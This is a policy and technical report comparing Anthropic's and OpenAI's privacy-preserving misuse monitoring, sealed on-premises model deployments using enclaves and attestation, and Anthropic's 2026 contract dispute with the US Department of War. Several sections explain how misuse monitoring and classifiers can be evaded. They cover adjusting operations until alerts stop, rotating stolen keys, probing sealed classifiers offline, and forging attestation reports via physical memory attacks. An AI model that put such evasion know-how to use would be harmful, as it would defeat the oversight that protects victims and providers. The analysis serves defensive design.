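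In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. That was a fair summary of the dispute in August, but two weeks later Anthropic went further than OpenAI by proposing that flags go directly to the customer.

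OpenAI planned to start rolling out PSP in September and publish a technical paper at the same time. By early December, neither the paper nor an announcement of general availability seems to have appeared. But OpenAI lists "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" among the data controls in its developer documentation, so some customers can probably use it.

The paper matters because the announcement leaves out the hardest part. Gogia thinks the design is entirely feasible but difficult to verify. A system can't detect behaviour over time without storing some record of it, and customers need to know what it stores. A note that an account asked about flaws in a named company's software on Monday would reveal almost as much as the conversation itself.

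Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that works on this problem. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about safety checks for hosted models, Tetali argues for technical guarantees that are stronger than a written policy. One of them is remote attestation, in which hardware proves to a distant party which software it is running. Tetali also lists difficulties, including appeals, security incidents and software updates. Updates are awkward because a customer who has verified one version of the monitoring software has to verify the next one too.

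### What zero retention leaves out

ZDR agreements had exceptions long before these systems, and most of them remain. Besides Anthropic's broad exceptions for legal duties and misuse, providers make several narrower ones:

- American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible examples so that a person can review them, even for ZDR customers. AWS may also store and review flagged material on Bedrock.
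- Some features can't work without storage. Anthropic gives the examples of uploaded files, large batches of requests and sessions with the agents it hosts.
- When customers use most of OpenAI's models through Bedrock, AWS keeps conversations that a classifier has flagged for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can ask for full ZDR instead.
- Consumer subscriptions have different rules. PSP doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT on OpenAI's free or personal paid plans.

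CX Today advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" covers logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts and answers. This is good advice, because a record that someone at a drug company triggered the biology classifier 40 times last week can be sensitive even if it includes none of the conversation.

The table below compares the two new systems with the rule they are meant to replace. The EFS column applies if the customer has chosen all the options.

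| | 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores conversations | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer, in its own cloud account | Customer; OpenAI in a version under development |
| Who controls the keys | Provider or cloud company; eligible customers can use their own | Customer | Customer, when OpenAI stores the data |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Approved reviewers at Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer's reviewers | Customer's reviewers; OpenAI if the customer shares it |
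| Who receives the flag | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI as a category and severity |
| Who can act on the flag | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer | Customer and OpenAI |
| What the customer takes on trust | Reviewers follow the access rules | The software keeps no copies and shows staff nothing | The same, and that the signal reveals no more than OpenAI describes |
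| What the provider takes on trust | Very little | Customer keeps honest records and investigates | Customer keeps honest records and shares a fair selection in an appeal |

### A stolen key, followed through both systems

Suppose a thief finds an API key that an engineer at an insurance company accidentally published, and uses it to attack a logistics firm. On Monday the thief asks the model which of the firm's systems are reachable from the internet. On Tuesday the model helps write a script that tries passwords. On Wednesday it sorts through the files on the first machine the thief broke into, and on Thursday it helps copy the customer database.

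Under EFS, these conversations go into the insurer's storage, along with thousands of others about insurance claims. The classifiers may block the password script. If they don't, the automated monitoring might detect on Tuesday evening that a key normally used for claims is now being used to study another company's network. It then sends the insurer a Safety Case. An analyst there opens the conversations, finds that no colleague is responsible, and cancels the key, so the thief loses access to the model before reaching the database.

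This approach depends on the analyst reading the Safety Case promptly. Some break-ins take only a few hours, so even an overnight delay could be too long. Large banks have people watching for alerts around the clock, but many smaller firms don't.

Under PSP, the insurer would get a similar alert, and OpenAI would learn the type and severity of the activity on the account, such as severe cyber activity. If nobody at the insurer responded, OpenAI could suspend the key. But it wouldn't know whether the activity came from a thief or from a penetration test that the insurer had commissioned. Suspending one key for a night is a reasonable precaution, but suspending the whole account could stop the insurer from paying claims, so OpenAI would want to ask first.

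Neither provider's staff would see the logistics firm's name, so they couldn't warn the firm. Under the 30-day rule, a reviewer could have read the flagged conversation and contacted the victim, as Anthropic did when it caught the Chinese espionage group. Now the insurer has to warn the firm, and it may hesitate to admit that its own stolen key helped the attacker. A contract could require customers to warn victims.

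The thief could also rotate among keys stolen from ten companies. Each company's storage would then contain about a tenth of the attack, perhaps too little to reveal a pattern. Anthropic introduced retention partly to compare records across accounts, and it is unclear how far EFS can do this when the accounts belong to customers with separate storage. If the systems detected anything, OpenAI would at least receive ten similar signals at about the same time, which might prompt it to investigate.

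### When the customer is the misuser

In the example so far, the insurer wants to stop the attack. An employer usually also wants to stop an employee who misuses the model, and is well placed to investigate. If that employee is on the security team that receives the flags, the employer can have a second team receive them too, much as banks do to prevent internal fraud.

The arrangement fails if the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse. A company might exist mainly to run scams, or a state agency might use the model to break into journalists' phones. The Safety Case then goes to the people it is about. They could ignore it, or use it to learn which of their methods the monitoring detects and keep changing the operation until the Safety Cases stop.

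Such a customer also controls the records, so it could delete them or withdraw the key that the monitoring software needs to read them. The provider could respond by refusing further requests until the records are readable again, just as Anthropic already rejects requests to its models from workspaces with retention off. The provider could also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that reveals almost nothing about the text but no longer matches if someone changes the text. Neither company explains in its announcement whether its system does anything like this.

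Anthropic still applies its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to all traffic, including traffic from customers with the temporary exemption. It can add instructions that steer the model away from a harmful answer, stop the model from answering, or act against the account. It can also withdraw the exemption in response to misuse, which would put the customer back under the 30-day rule. This penalty is much milder than a ban, so Anthropic can impose it on weaker evidence.

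AWS can ask a Bedrock customer to explain suspicious activity. If the customer doesn't reply, AWS can suspend them without first having to prove misuse.

But the provider can use these powers only if it knows that something is wrong. The real-time classifiers will catch a customer that openly asks for ransomware but miss a patient one whose requests all look innocent. If the Safety Case goes only to the customer, Anthropic's staff may know no more about a malicious customer than under ordinary ZDR. They would have to hear about the misuse from a victim, the police or another company.

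PSP is better in this respect because OpenAI learns of a problem even if the customer doesn't want it to. But the signal can't prove guilt. A fraudulent security company could answer every enquiry with a forged client letter and a few harmless conversations. OpenAI could ask for more and close the account if the answers were unconvincing, but it would sometimes close an honest customer's account too.

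The more often the customer is to blame, the more this weakness matters. Suppose that of 1,000 serious flags, 900 are false alarms, 90 come from stolen keys or rogue employees, and 10 come from malicious customers. If every flag goes to the customer, 990 reach someone with a good reason to resolve them. The provider would handle most of these worse because it can't read the conversations. But the malicious customers may include the most dangerous users, and sending them their own flags achieves nothing.

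A sensible arrangement would give the customer the full report at once and the provider only the category and severity. The provider would step in if serious flags continued after the customer claimed to have dealt with them. PSP comes close to this. A law firm may dislike the provider learning even this much about its clients' work, but it would lose far less confidentiality than under the 30-day rule.

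Anthropic partly avoids the problem by choosing who can join EFS. A scam company will find it harder to pass for a large bank than to open an ordinary account with a stolen card, and most of the campaigns Anthropic has described involved stolen keys or false identities. Customer-only flags therefore seem tolerable for well-known regulated companies, but they would be a poor choice as a policy for every business with an API account.

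Governments are harder to judge, because a foreign intelligence service can prove its identity and may regard its hacking as lawful. Its reviewers would then honestly close each Safety Case as authorised work.

### Confidentiality without continuity

Under both systems, the provider or its cloud partner keeps the weights. If EFS had existed in June 2026, its customers would have lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, keeping only 30 days of encrypted records. A PSP customer likewise depends on OpenAI and the government that regulates it for continued access.

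The systems also give customers little additional authority over use. Customers can decide how to respond to a flag, but Anthropic states that none of the EFS options changes how the model behaves. Classifiers that block a security team's work will still block it under any of these options.

Even the confidentiality is limited, because the prompts still pass through machines run by the provider or a cloud company. A bank may accept this for its contracts, but a ministry with an air-gapped network would have to run both the model and its monitoring on its own premises.

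## Sealed deployments: enclaves and remote attestation

A ministry with an air-gapped network can run a provider's model on its own premises without getting a readable copy of the weights, provided the hardware can keep the machine's owner out. Chipmakers mostly sell such hardware to customers who rent computers in someone else's data centre and don't want the operator to read their data. A sealed appliance reverses the roles, because the customer operates the machine and the provider wants to keep the weights inside it secret.

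### How an enclave works

An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the common kinds work. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each processor, which derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

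Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. Newer enclaves can hold a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so they can run ordinary AI software with few changes.

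Large models run mostly on accelerators, so the processor's enclave isn't enough to protect them. NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips have a confidential mode that isolates the accelerator's memory and encrypts the data passing between it and the processor.

Remote attestation lets a distant provider check which program is running, which encryption alone can't do. As a program loads, the hardware calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The processor signs a report containing this hash, and the provider compares it with the hash of the program it expects. Software starts in layers, from the firmware to the operating system to the application, and each layer hashes the next before starting it.

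The provider also has to choose the approved software carefully. If that software lets an administrator log in remotely, the administrator can change the system after the processor has signed its report. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe an example in Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many machines. Its administrators can enter a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary command and look at what is inside. Schambach and colleagues therefore release keys only to an application that has passed its own check, and they disable the functions that copy its memory. On a ministry's premises the administrator works for the ministry, so the provider would have to find and remove every such means of access before delivery.

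### Releasing the weights to a customer's machine

Schambach and colleagues built a system that withholds secrets until a machine has proved what it is running. A provider could use the same approach for a sealed model:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and delivers them to the site, but keeps the decryption key.
2. The customer switches the machine on, and the hardware measures the firmware, the operating system and the software that runs the model.
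3. The provider sends a random number that it has never used before. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created. The accelerator signs a report of its own.
4. The provider checks that both signatures come from genuine chips, that the manufacturers haven't withdrawn the certificates, and that the measurements match a version it has approved. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
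5. The provider encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key, so that only this enclave can recover it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering prompts.

The customer can copy the encrypted files but can't use them without the key. If one of its engineers changes the software, the measurement changes too, and the provider doesn't send the key. Schambach and colleagues' version of this check took only about 1.2 seconds on a server with an Intel processor and an H200 GPU.

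An air-gapped site can't exchange these messages with the provider over a network. The provider could instead send a technician with the key, or install a key service in a second enclave on the site. Schambach and colleagues also run their key service in an enclave. The machine has to be able to restart after a power cut when nobody from the provider is there, so the enclave can save the key in a form that only the same software on the same chip can read.

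Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the machine's owner may also replace saved data with an older version. This wouldn't matter much for a key that never changes, but the owner could reset a running count of suspicious requests by restoring last month's copy.

### Sealing a classifier in with the model

The approved software can include a classifier. The provider's program sends each prompt to the classifier, passes it to the model only if the classifier allows it, and checks the answer before returning it. The measurement then covers the classifier, its threshold and its rules for blocking. A customer who removes any of these loses the key and can't run the model. The customer also can't train away the model's refusals unless the provider offers fine-tuning as a feature.

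Sealing the model and classifier together is much better for the provider than handing over readable weights with a separate classifier, which anyone running the model can switch off. But sealing a classifier doesn't make it any better at recognising misuse, and the customer can look for weaknesses in private for as long as it likes. The provider of a hosted model might notice somebody sending hundreds of variations of the same prompt, whereas only the software inside a disconnected box can react to them.

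That software could, for example, lock a user's account after 20 blocked prompts in an hour. If the customer's administrator can unlock the account, the lock restrains a rogue employee but not the administrator. If only the provider can unlock it, a security team whose ordinary work triggers the classifier will repeatedly have to wait for a technician.

### Keeping prompts from the provider

A sealed appliance has to protect the provider's weights from the customer and the customer's prompts from the provider. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* treats these as separate aims, and a system can achieve one without the other.

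At an air-gapped site, the provider can't read the prompts because there is no network link, so the enclave adds little protection for them. A connected appliance is harder to trust because the provider's software handles every prompt and can also send data out of the building. The customer can see encrypted traffic leaving but not what it contains. To confirm that it contains no prompts, the customer would have to inspect the software, which the provider may want to keep secret along with the weights.

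Trask and colleagues, who work at Google and several testing organisations, ran into this difficulty when they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave. The enclave was meant to hide the outside testers' prompts from Google and Google's weights from the testers. The plan allowed Google to hide parts of its code, as long as those parts called only approved functions that couldn't send data out. Removing all of Google's proprietary functions was too much work, so the testers accepted some code that they couldn't check. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation reports.

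The experiment still showed that a company can run a proprietary model on somebody else's secret data without handing over the weights. But the testers had to trust Google more than the design intended, and a customer that buys a connected appliance will probably have to do the same.

Small open-source programs are much easier to check. Xie and colleagues built a relay that passes requests from users to AI providers, and the part that handles the text has only 851 lines of code. They planted ten violations of its security rules. One ordinary coding agent found eight of them, and another found all ten. A customer could therefore check a program of that size with little effort, but the software that runs Gemini is larger and partly secret.

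### Proving that a safeguard ran

An outsider may also want proof that the customer used a particular safeguard. For instance, a regulator might want to verify that a hospital's model runs with the filter the hospital describes.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for developers who offer an AI agent to the public and claim to use a guardrail, a filter on what the agent reads, writes or does. The developer puts an open-source guardrail in an enclave, inside a wrapper program that the hardware measures. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent and passes everything through the guardrail.

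For each response, the enclave signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the prompt and answer. A user can check offline that this guardrail handled this exchange, without seeing the agent's private instructions.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on an Amazon enclave. They simulated 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, 100 to alter the signed document and 100 to alter the response, and the verification step detected all of them. Running the guardrail and generating the response took 25 to 38% longer inside the enclave than outside it, and signing added about a tenth of a second.

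The server with the enclave cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the comparison server, which cost about 1 cent. The ratio is high because the comparison server was tiny and the enclave mainly needed more memory. The same increase in cents would hardly be noticeable next to the cost of a machine with eight accelerators.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising attestation that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless, as Xie and colleagues point out. If the guardrail misses a dangerous answer, the enclave still signs a valid attestation document. One of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material, and 41% of its flags were wrong. A malicious developer can also practise getting past an open-source guardrail in advance.

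In these experiments, Llama Guard and the agent's underlying model ran on other companies' servers, so the enclave could prove that it had contacted those companies but not what they had run. A sealed appliance could hold both the model and the classifier, which would make the proof more useful.

Providers may not want to publish their classifiers, since attackers could study them. But if the classifier is secret, outsiders can't calculate its expected hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that they can confirm only that something with a certain hash is running. Imamura proposes testing the secret code inside another enclave, which signs the results together with the code's hash. An outsider can then check that the machine runs the tested code without seeing the code.

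A developer could run many tests and publish only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises the people relying on the results to specify the tests. The prototype ran only a syntax check and a simple security scanner on Python scripts, a much simpler task than evaluating a misuse classifier. The idea still suits the problem well, because a national testing body could choose a secret set of attacks and an enclave could sign the classifier's score.

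Even a perfect proof that a safeguard ran covers only the machine that produced it. A ministry that can read the model's weights could show an auditor one server that has the classifier and run a second server without it. If the weights are sealed, the second server never gets the key to decrypt them. Proof that a safeguard ran is therefore much more useful when the customer can't copy the model.

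### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google sells two versions of Gemini that run on customers' premises, one connected and one air-gapped. The two versions have different protections, and only the connected one depends on a constant link to Google.

#### The connected version

The connected version runs on a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight H200 accelerators. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer is responsible for buying and maintaining this hardware, while Google supplies, deploys and manages the software. A Google technician installs it on site. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, and Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that these machines and attestation protect the weights and the prompts during use.

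The server has to stay online because its attestation service sends Google a regular signal, called a heartbeat. According to Google Cloud, if the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This is a good safeguard for Google because a customer who disconnects the server has little time to attack the model before it stops running. Google can probably also switch the model off by refusing to continue the heartbeat.

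The same feature makes the connected version a poor choice for a ministry that wants continuity. A damaged cable could stop the model in half an hour. A US order like the one Anthropic received in June could presumably do the same, even though the server is in the ministry's own basement.

Google also receives some information about how the server is running. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) mention metrics that go to Cloud Monitoring, Google's service for tracking performance, but don't mention prompts or misuse alerts.

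#### The air-gapped version

The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies. It became generally available in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). The US government had already authorised Google's air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret work by April of that year, according to Shirodkar's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (2025).

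Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* allow customers to use Google's generative models only through an API and in an installation that Google operates. Customers may not download any part of these models. Google is therefore responsible for updating Gemini, even though the machines are in the customer's building. Customers that operate other parts of the system must install each new release within 30 days of hearing about it.

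The terms also rely heavily on staff controls and physical security, which suggests that Google doesn't count on hardware alone to keep its weights secret. The customer must limit access to the models to a reasonable number of staff who need it, control external storage devices, keep access logs, and put the hardware in secured rooms in a building with surveillance. It must tell Google promptly if anyone else gains access.

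Google may log prompts and answers to prevent abuse when customers use some of its advanced models in Google's own cloud, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. It can't do this with the air-gapped version, which has no link to Google, but SiliconANGLE reported that this version has tools that detect harmful content locally. In *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, Sambi (2026) also announced a gateway that can log every request, which would let a customer investigate its own users.

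The terms require customers to report unauthorised access to the software and models, but they do not describe any automatic report to Google about harmful prompts. If a ministry employee tried to use Gemini to develop a weapon, Google would probably learn of it only if the ministry or someone working on the site reported it.

The customer may also be able to change the filters. Under the terms, a customer that disables or modifies safety filters, where the service permits this, is responsible for the output. A provider can seal a classifier so that the customer can't change it, but it can also let the customer turn it off.

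#### The Cirrascale appliance

VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the appliance that the cloud company Cirrascale announced in April. Either Cirrascale or the customer owns the appliance, a Dell server with eight NVIDIA accelerators. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, said the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If somebody tampers with the confidential computing protections, the machine shuts down, records the violation and has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

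Customers can update the model by briefly connecting the appliance to Google over a private line. Those that never allow a connection can have Cirrascale wipe the old server and bring a new one.

Driggers's description is hard to reconcile with Google's documentation for the connected version, which also runs on a Dell server with eight NVIDIA accelerators but shuts down after 30 minutes offline. Cirrascale offers both connected and fully air-gapped installations. It may have a separate arrangement with Google for the air-gapped ones, or it may be using "air-gapped" loosely. A buyer could check by disconnecting the server from the network for an hour and seeing whether it keeps running.

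The buyer should also test what happens after a power cut. If the model is only in volatile memory, a disconnected server cannot reload it when the power returns. The server may keep an encrypted copy on disk, since Google's certified server has six large drives for the virtual machines' data, but Driggers did not explain how a restart works.

| | Connected version | Air-gapped version | Cirrascale's air-gapped offer |
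|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Customer's own certified server | Supplied by Google | One server, owned by Cirrascale or the customer |
| Main protection for the weights | Confidential virtual machines and attestation | No downloads, restricted staff access and secured rooms | Confidential computing and volatile memory |
| Who updates the model | Google | Google, as operator | Google over a brief private link, or Cirrascale by swapping the server |
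| After an hour offline | Model has shut down | Model keeps running | Model keeps running, according to Cirrascale |
| What reaches Google | Heartbeat and operating metrics | Whatever people on the site report | No automatic misuse signal described |

Driggers also promised customers "full blown Gemini", but Google's documentation for the connected version lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model from 2025. Google has since offered newer Flash models in preview. Keeping its strongest models off customers' premises would be a reasonable precaution, because a thief would gain less.

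### Physical attacks on enclaves

An owner who can't break an enclave with software can still open the machine and attack the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which places a device between a processor and its DDR5 memory, the type that current servers use. Imamura reports that the researchers could extract the keys that sign attestation reports, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Similar attacks published earlier that year worked on machines with older DDR4 memory.

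Someone with such a key can sign a false report that a machine is running approved software in a genuine enclave. A provider following the procedure for releasing weights would find the signature valid and send the attacker the decryption key.

Intel and AMD responded that they did not design their enclaves to resist physical attacks of this kind. That position is fairly reasonable for a large cloud data centre, which has guards and cameras, and whose operator would lose a lot of business if it attacked its own customers. It is much less reassuring for a sealed appliance, because the party with a reason to attack owns the building and can work on the machine in private for years.

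A foreign intelligence service that wanted a leading model's weights would spend far more than $1,000. It would need to succeed only once, because the provider can't recover a stolen copy. The provider might not find out, since the original machine could keep working normally. A forged report would also hide the removal of a classifier. None of this would make the customer's prompts less safe from the provider, so the provider carries nearly all of the risk.

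Google's certified server for connected sites has DDR5 memory and uses Intel's attestation, so it is the general type of machine that TEE.fail threatens. This doesn't mean anyone has extracted Gemini from one. Cirrascale's tamper protection might detect a device attached to the memory connection, but Driggers gave too little detail to tell.

Chipmakers can respond to some flaws by updating the firmware and withdrawing approval of older versions. A provider would then refuse to send keys to machines that haven't installed the update. This helps less against physical attacks, which may require new hardware to stop, and it can't affect a disconnected machine that already has its key.

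Imamura recommends the simpler precaution of having a neutral third party host the machine, because it has no reason to cheat either side. A ministry could put its sealed model in a domestic company's data centre, where neither the ministry's engineers nor the provider's could open the case unsupervised. The ministry's data would stay in the country, but the ministry would depend on another company to keep the machine running, which many ministries will not accept for their most secret work.

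### How much an enclave slows a model down

The performance overhead of confidential computing can be small or large, depending on the conditions. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100. Google Cloud promises "minimal performance impact" for one of its newer confidential machines.

Schambach and colleagues measured much larger overhead on an H200, the accelerator in Google's certified server. They ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model with confidential mode on and off, and varied the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 64.

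| Measure | Overhead of confidential mode | When it was lower |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens produced per second | 35 to 63% | More requests at once |
| Time between tokens | 35 to 74% | More requests at once |
| Time to the first token | 11 to 38% | Longer prompts |

Most of the encryption happens on the connection between the processor and the accelerator. Each transfer needs extra copying, so confidential mode slows processing the most when the accelerator does little work between transfers. A large model spends longer on each step, which should reduce the slowdown, but if the model is spread over several accelerators, the traffic between them may also need protection. Newer hardware features could avoid much of the copying, but NVIDIA did not yet support them for these accelerators when Schambach and colleagues wrote.

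A busy ministry would handle many requests at once, so the lower end of the range is more relevant to it. At that end, it would need roughly a third to a half more hardware to do the same work. This is a substantial expense, but a government that already insists on its own air-gapped network will probably pay it. The figures may not apply to the Blackwell accelerators that Google now also offers.

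### Misuse at a disconnected site

A sealed, disconnected model keeps its local screening, and on-site software can link one user's requests over time. But the provider can't compare those requests with requests at other customers, and its patches arrive late.

Suppose someone publishes a new jailbreak. The provider can retrain the classifier for its hosted model and protect every user within days. It can send the same fix to a connected appliance. An air-gapped appliance stays vulnerable until a technician visits or a new server arrives, so a malicious employee can read about the jailbreak at home and try it at work the next day.

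Losing the comparison across customers matters less for the ministry than for an ordinary company. Much of the misuse that Anthropic found came from thieves using stolen API keys over the internet. An air gap prevents this, because a stolen key is useless to someone who can't reach the network. Misuse could still come from employees, whom the ministry can investigate itself, or from its leaders, whom the provider can't observe at all.

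If the provider learns from a newspaper that a government is using the model against journalists, it can withhold further updates and demand the machine back. The model will keep working in the meantime unless it needs an expiring permit to run.

Providers could recover a little of the monitoring they lose by collecting a summary at each service visit. The appliance would count serious flags by category, without recording any prompts, and the enclave would sign the counts. This would be a slower version of the short signal in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. The ministry could read the summary before it left the building, and the provider could ask about a sudden rise in attempted cyberattacks before installing a stronger model.

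## Contracts, licences and usage policies

A provider that can't see what happens on a customer's machines can still make the customer promise not to misuse the model. The promise can take three legal forms.

Everyone who opens an API account accepts the same usage policy, which the provider enforces by monitoring traffic and closing accounts, without going to court. Anthropic used this power to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). A provider can also cut off someone using a stolen key, even though that person never agreed to the policy.

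A negotiated contract covers one customer, often through a contractor that supplies the model as part of a larger product. It can allow uses that the provider's public usage policy forbids, or add duties such as keeping logs. A public licence on open weights is an offer to anyone who downloads them, so the provider usually doesn't know who has accepted it.

| | Usage policy on an API | Negotiated contract | Public licence on open weights |
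|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Every account holder | The customer, and any contractor that signs | Whoever accepts the licence |
| How a breach comes to light | The provider's own monitoring | Monitoring if the provider hosts the model; otherwise audits, the customer's reports or leaks | Luck, research papers or journalists |
| What the provider can do | Block requests or close the account | End the contract, withhold new versions or sue | Sue, if it can identify the user |

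Negotiated contracts matter most to governments that want to host their own models. In 2026, one such contract led to a public fight between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage terms were looser than the public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

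Amodei gave a different reason for each ban. On surveillance, he argued that the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

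Anthropic could not enforce either ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the program could not block anything.

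#### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials to include "any lawful use" language. According to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, he also called for models "free from usage policy constraints" in the same document.

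The Department had a serious argument, because elected governments, unlike software companies, answer for military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its bans only if officials called for permission in real time. An army could not plan operations that depended on such calls. But the bans themselves gave Anthropic no part in military decisions, and the California court found no evidence that the company had sought such a role beyond its usage policy.

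Michael's other complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor, reportedly Palantir, about the use of Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised the concern that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to the use. Asking the contractor was also one of the few ways Anthropic could have learned whether the Department was keeping to its terms.

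On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it needs for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. He refused on 26 February, but offered to keep the models available until a move to another supplier was complete.

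The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

#### Two laws and two rulings

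Hegseth relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The older law, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In March the California court suspended the measures challenged there, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. It found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition, that the Department had skipped required steps, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

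The evidence for retaliation is strong. The Department's whole case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. The government's lawyers also retreated from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department.

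The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Department's use of this law to exclude Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product in a way that denies its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department can't use systems "trapped in amber".

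Judge Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, so Henderson thought manipulation required deception, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

The majority was right that a customer with its own copy still depends on whoever trains the next model. But its reasoning applies equally to every other developer, so the Department could use the same label against any supplier that refuses a contract term. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

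Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force, but the section 3252 designation does not.

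Before the dispute, the Department already had much of what self-hosting customers want. Anthropic couldn't read the Department's prompts or turn the model off. The dispute arose anyway, over the wording of a contract and trust in future versions. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* therefore seems too optimistic in arguing that such conflicts don't arise when the government controls the weights, at least if the government also wants the provider's next model.

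### OpenAI's agreement with the Department

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day the government broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibitions: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two resemble Anthropic's bans, but the contract also lets the Department use the system for all lawful purposes.

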